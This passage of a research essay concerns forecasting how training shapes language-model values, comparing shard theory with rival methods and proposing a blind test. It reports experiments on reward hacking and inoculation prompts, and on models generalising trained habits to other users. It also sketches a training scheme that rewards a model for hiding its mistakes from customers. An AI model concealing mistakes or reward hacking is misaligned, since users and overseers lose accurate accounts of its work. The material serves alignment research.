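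Adding 100,000 closely matched lists gives

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

These figures are close to the measured rates, but Clarke and colleagues proposed the formula to explain results they already had. The formula doesn't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b, could learn the habit without added lists if it saw at least 50,000 of the original kind. It also leaves out the training algorithm, even though replacing the usual one with a simpler version stopped Gemma from learning the habit.

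The effect also occurred without a German-speaking copy or any other teacher. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give Michael obsolete names for birds. Training of this kind can lead a model to talk like someone from the nineteenth century. Qwen3-8B did so in 8.1 per cent of its answers to Michael when trained on these examples alone, and in 71.9 per cent when the training also included examples giving other users modern bird names.

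A similar interaction can weaken the protection from inoculation prompts. Dubiński and colleagues had found that models trained with such a prompt could still misbehave when a later prompt resembled it. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, all with an inoculation prompt. With that prompt present, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were instead harmless answers under an ordinary prompt, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent with the inoculation prompt but was only 4.5 per cent with the ordinary one.

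Turner's plan does use contrast, since it includes sapphires and chairs to make the agent attribute its rewards to diamonds. Psychologists had the idea much earlier. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model of conditioning in which two cues compete to predict an outcome, so showing an animal one cue without the outcome lets the other gain strength. Clarke and colleagues point out the resemblance to their own results. But neither Turner nor the older model gave the size of the effect in language models, and a developer who tested the 5,000 lists alone would have concluded that they were harmless. These experiments mostly trained the model on supplied answers rather than rewarding its own, so researchers still need to test how strongly rewards interact in this way.

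### A successful forecast in a small maze

*Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda from May 2026, comes closest to a working forecast. The researchers trained small networks to find objects in mazes. Each object had one of 24 combinations of colour and shape. A network first learned to go to one object, such as a black plus sign, and then to another, such as a red circle. The researchers later put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the network chose. The networks often preferred objects that shared a colour or shape with their training targets.

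There are 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 possible pairs of objects, but the researchers could summarise each agent's choices with just 24 scores. In their model, the probability of choosing object x over object y is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of x − score of y))

If a red cross has a score of 1.2 and a blue circle −0.5, the agent should choose the cross about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers also developed a method for predicting the scores from the sequence of training targets. It worked for sequences they had not used to develop it, so they could forecast an agent's choices without first observing that agent.

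This is the kind of map from training to values that Steiner asked for, and it shows that values can be predicted in at least one simple case. However, the forecasts came from a formula fitted to similar agents, not from shard theory. Each object also has the same score in every maze, which resembles a single ranking more than a set of influences triggered by context. The researchers plan to apply the method to shard theory later, but they first need to find out whether it works for language models. So far they have only indirect evidence that it will.

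### A blind forecasting test

Researchers could test shard theory's promise directly by asking shard theorists to forecast the results of training before it happens. Those forecasts would need to be compared with forecasts from serious rival methods. One such method, from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, is to work out how an AI with a given motive would act in training, then estimate how much those actions would help the motive survive into the deployed model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that reward-seeking is a natural candidate for such a motive because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, by the same author as the method, calls it "quite predictive" but acknowledges that it leaves out the effects of reflection.

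An independent team could train a small language model as an office assistant that sometimes makes mistakes. The team would reward the model for admitting its mistakes in some settings and hiding them in others.

| Schedule | Rewards | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | Admit mistakes in coding, hide them in emails to customers; tasks mixed together | The effect of setting |
| B | The reverse of A | Whether the pattern reverses |
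| C | As A, but all the coding comes first | Order |
| D | As A, but the email prompts say that customers have agreed to a bluffing game | Framing |
| E | As A, plus emails to colleagues in which admitting mistakes earns the reward | Contrast |

The team would repeat the five schedules with three other behaviours, such as asking permission, checking facts and saving money, for 20 schedules in total. It would train ten copies of the model on each schedule, each with a different random seed. Five shard theorists, five users of the behavioural selection model and five researchers with no theory to defend would work separately. They could examine the original model, the training data and the rewards, but not the trained copies.

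The test would also include forecasts from a simple program that finds the training task most similar in wording to each new situation and predicts that the model will do what earned reward there. Almost every theory predicts that agents will act as they did in similar situations, so shard theory should get credit only if its forecasts are more accurate than the program's.

Once the team had fixed the schedules, other people would write 30 new situations for each behaviour. Some would combine the training settings, such as an email to a customer about faulty code, while others would be unfamiliar, such as a hospital booking. Each forecaster would write down the probability p that a randomly chosen copy admits its mistake. As with the maze questionnaire, the score is the average squared gap, here between p and the proportion of trials in which the copies actually admit it, so lower is better.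 Here is an example with three situations and invented figures:

| Situation | What happened | Shard theorists | Behavioural selection | Similarity program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Refund request | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hospital booking | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| **Score** | – | **0.005** | **0.034** | **0.012** |

The shard theorists' squared gaps are 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.01, which average 0.005. They do best in this example, mainly because they came closest on the hospital booking, the least familiar situation.

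Each group's forecast would be the median of its members' answers. Shard theory would fail the test unless its forecasts beat those of each of the three competitors on at least 15 of the 20 schedules. If the schedules were independent, a method would beat an equally good competitor that often only about 2 per cent of the time. Shard theory would also fail if the five shard theorists disagreed with one another as much as they did with the other groups, because the theory would then not be determining their forecasts.

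If copies trained on the same schedule differed in their values more than copies trained on different schedules, even the best forecasters could predict little, and there would be no usable map from training to values for models of this kind, whichever theory was right. If shard theory passed, the organisers could test whether its supporters can also design training that produces chosen values. They would give each group a target, such as a model that admits mistakes to everyone except opponents in a game. Each group would design a training schedule to produce that model, and the independent team would train models on it.
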